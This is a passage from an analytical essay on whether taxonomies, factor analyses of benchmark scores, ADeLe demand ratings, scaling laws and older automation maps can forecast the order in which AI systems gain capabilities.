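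Exporting two products together is also an unreliable sign that they share inputs. *Machine learning to assess relatedness* (2022) gives the example of coral jewellery and seafood. A country with a coast may export both, but a single firm usually deals in one or the other. For one oven maker, a product space built from countries' exports gave newspapers as the most likely next product, because many countries export both ovens and newspapers. A model trained on data about firms gave electric heaters instead.

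Even the better forecasts were usually wrong about any particular product. *Product Progression* (Albora, Pietronero and colleagues, 2021) describes one success, in which a model picked out electrical transformers as a likely new export for Bhutan several years before Bhutan began exporting them competitively. But among the ten most likely new products for each country, the best model was right about 5.8%, compared with 3.9% for the simple rule. The paper's error rates imply that only about 0.6% of all candidate products became competitive exports, so the best model's choices were roughly nine times as likely to come true as random ones, and the simple rule's about six times.

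### Probabilities instead of vacancies

Shared inputs play part of the role in these forecasts that a common cause plays in the periodic table. They make some next steps easier than others, so a map that measures them well can show which steps are more likely. But nobody has to take those steps. A country with everything it needs to make transformers may never make them, and that wouldn't show that the map was wrong. These forecasts therefore have to be judged over many cases, by whether the steps rated likelier happen more often.

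People can also act on the forecasts. Tacchella and colleagues say that the World Bank and the European Commission have started using such methods to advise on development. If a government subsidises an industry because a map shows it nearby, the map helps bring about the result it predicted. Alshammari and colleagues likewise chose an empty cell and then filled it themselves. Mendeleev's predictions could encourage chemists to look for gallium, but they couldn't affect whether gallium existed.

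A capability map could rank abilities by how likely they are to arrive next, as the better export models rank products, if it accurately measured the skills, data and tools that different abilities share. Its makers would also have to show that the map predicts better than a simple rule based on how well models already perform each task.

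## Do AI capabilities fall into natural groups?

A map based on shared skills is useful only if some abilities tend to occur together. Some researchers have looked for such groups by starting with a list of abilities, usually human ones, and testing models on each. Others have started with the scores of many models and looked for tests on which the same models do well.

### Lists borrowed from human psychology

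*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed the mental versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, the paper adapts the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of people's test results. It scores AI on ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57.

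| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

The totals depend on how the researchers divided the abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a standard version of the theory has sixteen broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones. But they also redrew the rest. The standard version has two kinds of knowledge and a single ability for storing and retrieving long-term memories, while theirs has one kind of knowledge and two memory abilities. If they had kept long-term memory as one ability and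 weighted the resulting nine equally, GPT-5 would have scored

(9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 2 + 4 + 6 + 3) / 90 = 61%.

According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the choices that the theory leaves open include the weights, how to adapt human tests to machines and how to combine scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects in particular to the equal weights. A model that retains nothing new between sessions could still earn nine points for speed, and Reynolds doubts that we should call it generally intelligent.

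The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published its AI Capability Indicators in 2025. The nine scales cover language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and critical thinking; knowledge and memory; vision; manipulation of objects; and robotic intelligence. Each scale has five levels, from problems that AI has already solved to performance that covers every aspect of the human ability. Experts estimated the level where no suitable tests existed. The published ratings describe the AI of November 2024, so they are long out of date. The OECD planned to start anticipating breakthroughs in 2026 by asking experts to study research plans, rather than by inferring breakthroughs from the scales.

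In March 2026, Google DeepMind published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, in which Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues list eight basic faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. They add two that combine the others, problem solving and social cognition. They propose giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults, then reporting the percentage of people that a system outperforms on each faculty. They call the list a starting point, and think it likely that some human abilities don't matter for AI and that AI systems have processes that people lack.

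The most detailed list is in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, July 2026), which sorts 91 skills into 14 domains and arranges the domains in three layers, partly by how early they develop in children. The layers could predict the order in which AI gains abilities if the higher layers depend on the lower ones. Fang and colleagues have not tested this in AI, and they point out that models often succeed at tasks that people find advanced while making mistakes in counting. They also sorted nearly 16,000 research papers by domain, and six of the 14 domains each appeared in fewer than 2% of them. This shows that researchers have neglected those domains, but not that AI lacks the abilities in them.

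The four schemes disagree about which abilities form groups.

| Ability | Hendrycks and colleagues | OECD | Google DeepMind | Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | part of reasoning | no separate group | part of executive functions | grouped with decision-making |
| Metacognition | no separate group | grouped with critical thinking | separate group | separate group |
| Creativity | no separate group | separate group | no separate group | grouped with innovation |
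| Speed | separate group | no separate group | no separate group | no separate group |

Whewell thought a natural classification should come out the same whichever features people use to draw it up. These capability taxonomies disagree with one another, as did the naturalists who sorted animals into groups of two, five or seven. Even full agreement would have been weak evidence that AI capabilities fall into natural groups, because the taxonomies draw on much of the same research into human thinking.

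None of the four schemes has a group for any dangerous capability. A cyberattack, for example, would require knowledge, reasoning and planning, but the schemes don't show how much of each it would need. A forecaster who knew a model's level on every scale would still have to work out whether the model would first become able to break into a network or to help grow a virus.

### Finding groups in test scores

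The other way to map AI capabilities doesn't require a list of abilities. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains that researchers borrow a method psychologists use on people's test results, treating AI models as the test-takers and tasks as the test questions.

Suppose many models take tests in algebra, geometry, French and German. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, and 1 is a perfect match. Say the correlation is 0.8 between the two mathematics tests, 0.8 between the two language tests, and 0.3 between any mathematics test and any language test. Principal component analysis looks for the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the variance, a measure of how much the models differ. In this example that sum gives all four tests equal weight, and its share of the variance is

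(1 + 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.3) / 4 = 60%.

The method then looks for the largest pattern in what is left. Here that is the contrast between mathematics and languages, with a share of

(1 + 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.3) / 4 = 30%.

The remaining 10% of the variance separates algebra from geometry and French from German. If the correlation between mathematics and languages were 0.7 instead of 0.3, the general component would account for 80% of the variance and the contrast between the two subjects for only 10%. Groups therefore stand out only when tests correlate much more strongly within them than between them.

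Factor analysis is a related method that separates what the tests share from what is particular to each. Researchers can use it to describe the same scores either as a general factor and a contrast or as correlated mathematics and language factors. Two studies can therefore report different numbers of factors without disagreeing much about the scores.

### One factor or three

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed how 29 models performed on 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word of a text) and reasoning. These explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance in performance. The factors were moderately correlated, so a single general factor might explain part of the same pattern.

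The results come from a small sample. The three-factor model scored 0.70 on a common measure of fit, for which researchers usually want at least 0.95. A second statistical method, better suited to small samples, gave similar factors. But the reasoning factor depended heavily on two closely related OpenAI models, which scored 3.58 and 3.11 on it, while no other model scored above 1.04. I estimate from the published scores that those two models account for more than three quarters of the variation in reasoning.

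Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample, with 591 models and 12 tests. They found a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variance and a weaker factor that combined knowledge with reading. They had expected four groups from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory: reasoning, mathematics, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge. The statistical model with those groups did not give a meaningful solution. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for people.

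Ilić and Gignac ran the most direct test of whether human ability groupings carry over to AI, and they mostly didn't. The result isn't decisive, because two of the three reasoning tests consisted of mathematics problems, and knowledge and reading are hard to separate in people too. The researchers also reached an acceptable fit only after trying several models and adding extra links between three pairs of tests, so their final structure was partly adjusted to fit the data.

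The choice of tests explains some of the difference between these two studies, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) compares. Burnell and colleagues included several tasks that directly measured next-word prediction, and these formed their own factor, while Ilić and Gignac included no such tasks. Burnell and colleagues warned that the results of any factor analysis depend on the tasks in it.

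Later studies also found one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the top factor explained almost 70%, although up to three factors were larger than chance would produce.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis by a research group that tracks AI progress, found a general component that explained about half the variance in benchmark scores. A second component was barely distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on it were good at operating computers and office tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.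 The analysts filled in missing benchmark scores using those of similar models, which probably made the general component look somewhat stronger than it was.

Epoch AI also compared benchmarks directly and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. If the language example used these correlations, the general component would account for 79% of the variance and the contrast between groups only 11%. Knowing whether a benchmark is labeled "coding" or "mathematics" therefore helps little in predicting which models will do well on it.

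Some of this agreement comes from mixing old models with new ones. A model from 2019 will do worse than one from 2025 on almost any test, even if the tests have nothing else in common. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) removed the effect of release dates from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. The general component's share fell from 90% to 77%, so most of it remained.

Krakauer also divided the models by period and analysed four benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

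| Period | Models | Average correlation | General component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer says the figure fell from 92% to 64% because developers began to specialise, especially by building models that reason at length before answering. That is plausible, but the 64% figure comes from only four models, too few for a significance test on four benchmarks. By then, the best models also all scored close to the maximum on some of the benchmarks. The small differences between their scores may be mostly noise, which would lower those benchmarks' correlation with the others.

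Another argument for specialisation is weaker than it looks, because its method could produce nearly the same result without any trade-off between abilities. After removing the general component from the five benchmarks, Krakauer found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and interpreted this as a trade-off. But removing the general component is roughly the same as subtracting each model's average score. The remaining scores must then add up to about zero for every model, so a model that is above its own average on one test must be below it on others. For five equally weighted tests, this alone produces an average correlation of −1 / (5 − 1) = −0.25.

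### One ability, or many improved together

Greg Burnham, who wrote Epoch AI's analysis of the Claude component, asks whether the general factor is "deep" or "contingent". If it is deep, performance on seemingly unrelated tasks depends on a single underlying ability, and improving that ability makes the model better at everything. If it is contingent, developers have to work on each ability separately, but they improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases.

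If the factor is deep, training a model only to do mathematics would also make it better at hacking, and dangerous abilities would tend to arrive in order of difficulty. If it is contingent, they would arrive in the order in which developers worked on them or on something closely related, so a forecaster would learn more from companies' training plans than from their models' general scores.

Burnham finds examples of both in the history of AI. AlphaGo played Go better than any person and could do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, yet they outperformed specialised programs at many language tasks. Burnham takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

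The scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-5 are also evidence against a purely deep factor. Seven of the ten abilities improved, but speed and the two kinds of long-term memory didn't change. The score for storing new memories stayed at zero because better reasoning alone can't make a model keep what it learns between conversations.

There is a third possibility, which the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed for people in 1916 and Krakauer mentions. Suppose there are 1,000 small, independent skills, and each task uses 700 of them chosen at random. Any two tasks then share about 490 skills, and if every skill counts equally, the correlation between their scores is 490 / 700 = 0.7. Four such tasks would produce a general component with

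(1 + 3 × 0.7) / 4 = 78%

of the variance, although no general ability exists. Thomson's idea needs neither one deep ability nor a developer who works on every task separately, because improving a skill helps with every task that uses it.

A developer could help decide between these explanations by training two versions of a model, one with material about cyberattacks and one without, and giving both the same hacking test. If the version without that material did much worse, hacking ability would depend mostly on specialised training, as the contingent view suggests.

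A small loss would be harder to interpret. It would fit the deep view, but hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming, which both versions would still have learned. Thomson's overlapping skills would therefore explain the result equally well.

A better test would remove programming material instead and compare the effects on hacking, mathematics and biology. If the general factor reflects a single underlying ability, hacking performance should fall only slightly more than the other two. For now, overlapping skills seem the best explanation because they account for the general factor and allow for abilities, such as memory storage, that share little with the rest. If that is right, a developer can't assume that a model without cyberattack training will be bad at cyberattacks.

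### Abilities that no model has

For forecasting, a more basic problem than the number of factors is that factor analysis relies on differences between models' scores. If every model scores zero on a test, its correlation with any other test is undefined because the scores don't vary, so researchers have to leave it out. Scores from GPT-4 and its contemporaries could not have revealed memory storage as a separate ability if none of those models had it.

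The same thing happens when every model gets nearly full marks. The method can therefore detect only abilities that some models have and others lack. It cannot detect a wholly new ability until a model has acquired it. Chemists had the same difficulty with the noble gases, because they knew of no elements in that column of the periodic table.

Testers can partly avoid this by giving credit for partial success, since models may differ in how far they get on a task that none of them can finish. But someone must first think of the task and divide it into steps, and the factor analysis doesn't help with that.

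Lists fixed in advance do better here. Hendrycks and colleagues included memory storage because people have that ability, although neither model scored a point on it. This empty place has a reason behind it, unlike a blank in the alphabetical grid, but it doesn't show when developers will fill it or whether they will try. A list of human abilities also has no place for abilities people lack. The OECD distinguishes AI that does human tasks faster or more accurately from AI that does something no human can, and has left the second kind for a possible extension of its scales.

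### The conditions for prediction

The third premise was that capability maps meet, or could meet, the four conditions that allowed some classifications to predict. At present they meet only one of these conditions, and only in part.

Capability taxonomies mostly lack an independent way to rank abilities. The general factor ranks models, but a forecaster needs to rank abilities to predict which comes next. Task difficulty would provide that ranking if people could measure it without first seeing which tasks models fail. The OECD's levels don't meet this condition because experts set the lowest level by what AI had already achieved. More promising measures are how long a task takes a skilled person and the ratings in ADeLe, a set of scales for how much of each ability a task demands.

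No capability map has a rule for telling whether it is complete. Gell-Mann could say that one particle was missing because his theory required a family of ten, but nothing in psychology or computer science requires AI to have a particular number of abilities. The Google DeepMind researchers expect to find processes in AI that aren't on their list.

Capability maps come closest to meeting the condition of a common cause, because models learn from similar data by similar methods, and larger ones tend to do better at most things. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the correlation between a model's size and its general ability was 0.54, so size could account for less than a third of the differences in ability (0.54 squared is 0.29). Size is also a poor guide to filling gaps in a map. Unlike an atom's nuclear charge, it suggests only that a model will be fairly good at most tasks, not which new one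 it will manage. Overlap in the skills that tasks require would be more useful, as it was for predicting exports, but nobody has measured it for a broad range of AI abilities.

Capability groups aren't stable either. In Burnell and colleagues' 2023 sample, models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting text, so a change in training methods can alter which abilities go together. In Krakauer's data, competition mathematics and graduate-level science had a correlation of 0.92 between March 2023 and March 2024, after removing the general component. Over the next six months, the correlation was 0.13. Each figure comes from only seven models, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, a forecaster who grouped the two subjects together in early 2024 would have needed to check that grouping again by autumn with newer models.

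## Predicting how models do on tasks they have not been tested on

Researchers can't run a factor analysis on a task until several models have tried it. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* by rating what each task demands, which requires no test results. Their system, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. Its ratings could give capability maps the independent ordering variable that most of them lack. Zhou and colleagues tested how well the ratings predict which tasks a model will get right.

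### Rating tasks and models on the same scales

ADeLe has 18 scales. Eleven are for mental abilities, such as logical reasoning, understanding text and judging what one does and doesn't know. Five are for knowledge, from everyday facts to natural science. The last two measure how unusual a task is and its "volume", which rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs. Both can make a task harder without requiring a different skill. A separate figure, "unguessability", is the chance that a random guess will be wrong, such as 75% for a question with four options.

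A rating of 0 means that a task doesn't need the ability, and the top rating is "5 or more". In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues explain that the levels reflect how rare success is among people. At level 3, a group of 10³ people should have a 95% chance of including someone who succeeds, which means that about 3 people in 1,000 can do the task. At level 4, about 3 in 10,000 can. Raters choose a level using written descriptions, each with three sample questions, rather than by measuring how many people succeed.

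Zhou and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the rater because they needed 289,944 ratings. They also had five people rate a sample and settle their differences. Agreement between these people and GPT-4o averaged 0.86, on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

GPT-4o was also one of the models Zhou and colleagues tested, so its ratings might have reflected which tasks were hard for it. When they used the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 as the rater instead, the predictions were about as good, and GPT-4o was still the easiest model to predict. This makes the worry less serious, although the two raters were probably trained on much of the same text.

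The researchers measure a model's logical reasoning using the tasks on which no other demand is rated higher than logic. They fit an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate at each level, and the model's ability score is roughly the level at which the curve falls to 50%. For example, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. Adding many harder questions to the test would lower the model's average mark but should hardly change this score. The ratings stop at 5, but some models score higher. Those scores depend partly on the curve's built-in assumption that every model's success rate falls to zero by level 20.

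### One task worked through

Suppose a laboratory wants a model to work out from its notes which bottle somebody mislabelled. The table gives invented figures for four of the scales. Its last column uses the formula

chance = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − demand)),

which gives 50% when the ability equals the demand.

| Scale | Task's demand | Model's ability | Chance of success on this scale alone |
|---|---|---|---|
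| Logical reasoning | 3 | 4.5 | 82% |
| Natural science | 4 | 3 | 27% |
| Quantitative reasoning | 2 | 4 | 88% |
| Written expression | 1 | 4 | 95% |

If the model fails, the likely reason is that it doesn't know enough chemistry. The overall chance of success is harder to work out. Zhou and colleagues tried several ways of averaging the separate chances, including the geometric mean, which here gives

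(0.82 × 0.27 × 0.88 × 0.95)^(1/4) ≈ 66%.

That seems too high for a model that lacks the necessary chemistry, because an average lets good writing make up for missing knowledge. Multiplying the four chances without taking the root gives less than 20%, which would be right only if the model needed all four abilities and they failed independently.

The main version of ADeLe's predictor is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that learn from a model's earlier results. Each tree uses yes-or-no questions, such as whether a task's demand for natural science is above 3, to sort the earlier tasks into groups with similar ratings. The tree's forecast for a new task is the model's success rate on the group that task belongs to, and the forest averages the forecasts from all the trees. If the model had solved about 30% of the earlier tasks with ratings like the new task's, the forecast would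 be about 30%.

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate forest for each model. Each forest uses a task's ratings and the model's record but not the model's ability scores, so good predictions support the task ratings more directly than they support the ability profiles.

### How good the predictions were

The test used 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which included law school entrance exams, chemistry problems and medical calculations. The 15 models came from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. The weakest answered 10% of the questions correctly, and the strongest, OpenAI's o1, answered 84%.

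Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the predictor gave a higher probability to a random question the model got right than to a random one it got wrong. Suppose a predictor gave 90%, 70% and 40% to three questions the model got right, and 60% and 20% to two it got wrong. It put five of the six pairs in the correct order, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. Using the model's average score for every question does too, because that forecast doesn't separate easy questions from hard ones.

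The researchers tested the forests on new questions from familiar tasks, on tasks left out of the training data, and on whole benchmarks left out of it. They compared ADeLe with two methods that use only a question's wording. One was a small Llama model trained to predict success, and the other represented each question by the average of numerical codes for its words. In the supplement, they also tested a much simpler method, in which GPT-4o rated each question's overall difficulty from 1 to 5. The averages below give more weight to stronger models.

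| What the predictor used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ADeLe measures | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most useful ADeLe measures | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| One difficulty rating | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Wording, with a trained Llama model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Wording, with averaged word codes | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks ADeLe tied with the trained Llama model, but it did better as the questions became less familiar. Its probabilities were also closer to the actual success rates on new benchmarks, differing by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the Llama model.

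Microsoft's summary of the research, *ADeLe*, gives a higher figure, "~88% accuracy" in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B do on new tasks. This seems to be the AUROC of the predictions for those two models on familiar tasks, which was 0.88 and 0.87. On new benchmarks it was 0.83 and 0.82. AUROC also isn't the percentage of predictions that were right.

The single difficulty rating is the most important comparison for judging whether a detailed taxonomy is worth the trouble. On new benchmarks it scored 0.20 above guessing and ADeLe scored 0.25 above, so the single rating achieved about four-fifths of ADeLe's improvement over guessing, as we would expect if a general factor accounts for most of the differences between models. The extra scales still helped, but six measures did almost as well as nineteen. Zhou and colleagues picked those six after seeing which ones mattered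 most, which slightly inflates their score.

Some taxonomies did worse than the single rating. Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to sort learning goals into six levels, from recalling facts to evaluating ideas, scored 0.66 on familiar tasks. So the results support rating tasks by their demands, but they don't show that ADeLe's 18 scales are the natural way to divide ability.

ADeLe was also less reliable for newer reasoning models, which reason at length before answering. Its AUROC for GPT-4o fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks, while its AUROC for o1, a reasoning model, fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Most other reasoning models had drops similar to o1's. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of this to a shortage of questions hard enough for the best models. If they are right, harder questions would help, but someone would have to keep adding them as models improved.

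### From weaker models to stronger ones

A developer can't use ADeLe's predictor on a model that doesn't exist yet, because it needs that model's own results. Scaling laws can help. These curves relate a model's performance to its size or to the amount of computation used to train it. Fitting one normally means training several models of different sizes in the same way, which is expensive.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, studied 77 public models from 21 families. A family, such as Llama 2, is a set of models that a developer has released in several sizes. In a principal component analysis of the models' scores on standard benchmarks, the first component explained nearly 80% of the variance. The next two, which mostly reflected reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%.

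Two equations then connect training to a harder task. Within a family, a component *S* rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the training computation *C*:

*S* = θ × log *C* + ν.

The constants θ and ν differ between families, because some developers get more ability out of the same computation. The chance of success on the harder task depends only on the components, in the same way for every family. With a single component it is

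chance = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β*S*)).

Suppose that α is −2 and β is 1. A model with *S* = 1 then has a 27% chance of success, and one with *S* = 2 has a 50% chance. If using ten times as much computation adds 1 to *S* in some family, its developer can expect that increase to raise the chance of success from 27% to 50%. Because all families share the second equation, researchers can fit it using weak models from many families.

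Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to weaker models and checked them against stronger ones. From models below the level of GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent on tasks with many steps. They also predicted some abilities that other researchers had thought appeared suddenly in large models. These tests used models that already existed, but the team also registered its curves in advance so that they could be tested on future models.

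The method makes a stronger kind of prediction than ADeLe does, since it can cover larger models. But fitting its second curve requires an existing test for the harder task, on which some of the weaker models do better than chance.

### Three methods compared

Ryan Kearns compared observational scaling laws with two other methods in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using 4,395 open models and 19 sets of questions. In one set, models had to detect sarcasm, and in another they had to name the shape a piece of drawing code would produce. Kearns withheld one set at a time and estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then estimated how those capabilities related to scores on the withheld set, using only the models with the lowest 80% of scores on it, and used that relationship to predict the scores of the top 20%.

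The simplest method used only a model's size, measured by its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. The second used Ruan and colleagues' approach, principal component analysis, with five components. Kearns's own method estimated underlying capabilities that depend partly on size. It also allowed for errors specific to each set of questions, such as those caused by confusing instructions, which principal component analysis would treat as part of a model's ability.

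The table shows the average squared errors for the top models, measured on a log-odds scale rather than in percentage points. Lower is better. The last column leaves out one set, a puzzle about when somebody could have been free to go somewhere, on which all three methods did badly.

| Method | All 19 sets | Without the worst set |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities combined with size | 1.156 | 0.89 |
| Observational scaling laws | 1.473 | 0.99 |
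| Size alone | 3.561 | 2.35 |

Both methods that used capabilities predicted better than model size alone on all 19 sets. Knowing how a model does on other tasks helps to predict how it will do on a new one.

The evidence that Kearns's method beats observational scaling laws is much weaker. The method did better on 12 of the 19 sets, and a single set accounts for about 70% of the difference in average error. Kearns reports that the difference isn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.637), but that test treated the two lists of errors as unrelated. Comparing the methods set by set is fairer because some sets were harder for both, but it still gives a *p* of about 0.18.

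Kearns also chose the top 20% of models by their scores on the withheld questions, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. Models chosen this way were partly lucky, so any method will tend to predict scores that are too low for them. Fitting the methods to models released before some date and testing them on later ones would be closer to forecasting. It would also allow a comparison with a curve fitted to past scores, which is a stronger baseline than model size.

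### What a forecast over time would need

None of ADeLe's 20 benchmarks tests hacking or making weapons. Most of the questions resemble exam questions, whereas a cyberattack takes many steps and the attacker has to react to what happens. Researchers could rate such tasks on the same scales, but they would need to check the predictions again and keep the predictor from counting refusals as failures.

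A forecast of which ability comes next would also need to account for how fast each ability score is rising. Suppose a model can do a task once its scores meet all the task's demands, and the best model scores 3 for natural science and 4 for logical reasoning. Task A demands 4 for natural science and 3 for logical reasoning, and task B demands 3 and 5. Models will be able to do task A first if the best natural science score rises by a point before the best logical reasoning score does.

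| Yearly rise in natural science | Yearly rise in logic | Task A becomes possible | Task B becomes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | in 2 years | in 1 year |
| 1 | 0.5 | in 1 year | in 2 years |

The tasks have the same ratings in both rows, but their order is reversed. If all the scores rose together, a single difficulty rating would be enough to order the tasks. Separate scales become more useful the more the scores' growth rates differ, but the forecaster then has to predict each rate.

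The ADeLe data provide some evidence about those speeds. Among the models Zhou and colleagues tested, larger ones mainly had more knowledge, while those trained to reason at length were better at logic, mathematics and, more surprisingly, judging what other people think. A forecaster who expected developers to concentrate on reasoning could therefore expect task B first. Size alone would be a poor guide, because the largest model in each of two families was only slightly better than the next largest on nearly all the scales.

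Observational scaling laws could supply part of what is missing, since they relate abilities to training computation. Using them to predict when abilities will arrive would also require forecasting how much computation developers will use and how efficiently they will use it. Efficiency is difficult to forecast because each new model family has its own values of θ and ν, which nobody can measure until the family's first models exist.

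When every current model fails a task, ADeLe's ratings may show which ability is holding the models back, but only if one of the scales covers that ability. For example, ADeLe has no scale for remembering things between conversations. A task that depends on such memory could get low ratings on all 18 scales, and the predictor would wrongly forecast success for a model without that memory.

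## Maps that said which human skills AI would match first

ADeLe's ratings give an order of arrival only if the forecaster knows how fast each ability will improve. Several other maps directly predict which human skills machines will match first. Because these maps date from the 1980s to 2024, many of their predictions can now be checked.

The scoring has to separate errors of date from errors of order. A forecaster who predicts that every ability will arrive ten years later than it does still has the order right, which is what the fourth premise requires.

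### Old skills and new ones

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec noticed that reasoning was easy for computers, while seeing and moving, which any toddler can do, were very hard. This became known as Moravec's paradox. In *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) gives the example that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but couldn't mark out the cats in a photograph as well as a person until the 2010s.

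Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has been improving sight and movement for far longer than abstract reasoning, so the older skills are better engineered and harder to copy. This gives his map two of the properties that helped the periodic table. It orders skills by age, which people can estimate without looking at any AI system, and it has a common cause for why some skills are harder to copy than others.

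Erdil thinks a skill's age isn't enough to make it hard for AI to match. Basic communication is very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He thinks the skill must also have mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction. Being good at communicating, he says, is of little use to an animal whose companions are bad at it.

Erdil also argues that evolution could improve how the brain is built and how it learns, but not what it knows, because the genome is too small to specify that. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, while recording the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections would take about 100 terabytes at one byte each. He thinks the brain's design and learning methods are still better than those AI developers use for old, vital skills. Developers can make up for worse methods with more data, so he expects AI to match a skill early if evolution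 has done little to improve it and training data are plentiful.

In December 2024 he used this to rank human skills by how soon AI would match them. He put mathematics, the abstract parts of scientific research, software engineering, arts such as novel-writing and parts of senior management early, and car repair, plumbing and surgery late. The order has held so far. AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics, while people still do nearly all the plumbing and surgery. But the ranking partly reflected what was already known, because OpenAI's o1 was good at mathematics by then.

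Evolutionary age works less well as a guide over the longer record. Recognising objects is an ancient skill and research mathematics a very recent one, yet programs matched people at marking out objects more than ten years before AI solved major open problems. Erdil can explain this by the abundance of photographs. But a map with two variables that can give opposite predictions needs a weight for each, and he doesn't provide them.

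Erdil does suggest a way to measure the evolutionary part. People differ little in skills that selection has worked on heavily, such as walking, but a lot in recent ones, such as mathematical research. The larger the gap between typical people and the best, given equal training, the sooner AI should match the skill, though Erdil presents this gap as only one signal among many. Researchers could measure the gap for hundreds of tasks and compare the results with the dates on which AI succeeded, but nobody seems to have done so.

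### Three bottlenecks and 702 occupations

In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne published the best-known of these maps, which ranked jobs rather than skills. They named three bottlenecks to automation: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. They represented these with nine ratings, including manual dexterity, originality and negotiation, from a US government database of occupations.

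To turn the ratings into probabilities, they asked machine-learning researchers to help them label 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model on these examples and used it to estimate, from the ratings, the probability of automation for each of 702 occupations. Jobs with a probability above 70% made up 47% of US employment, a figure that became famous.

All the information about automation in the probabilities came from the 70 labels, which were opinions. The model could show that these opinions were consistent with the ratings, but not that they were right. According to the New Statesman, the OECD reused the same labels but allowed for differences between people in the same occupation, and got different predictions. Frey replied that the OECD hadn't published enough data to show that differences within occupations were the reason.

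Frey and Osborne expected the jobs at high risk to become automatable within perhaps a decade or two, so the predicted dates are only now arriving, but the predicted order already looks doubtful. They gave restaurant cooks a 96% probability of automation and roofers 90%, but writers and software developers about 4% and mathematicians 5%. By 2026 AI could do much of the work of writers, software developers and mathematicians, but it still couldn't install a roof.

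Ten years later, Frey and Osborne reconsidered their map in light of chatbots in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*. According to a summary from the Oxford Internet Institute, they now expected remote jobs to be more likely to be automated and in-person communication skills to become more valuable. They expected firms to usually keep a person in charge because AI makes things up, and to hesitate to use it where mistakes have serious consequences. They still considered creative jobs less prone to automation, although easier production might mean more competition and lower pay.

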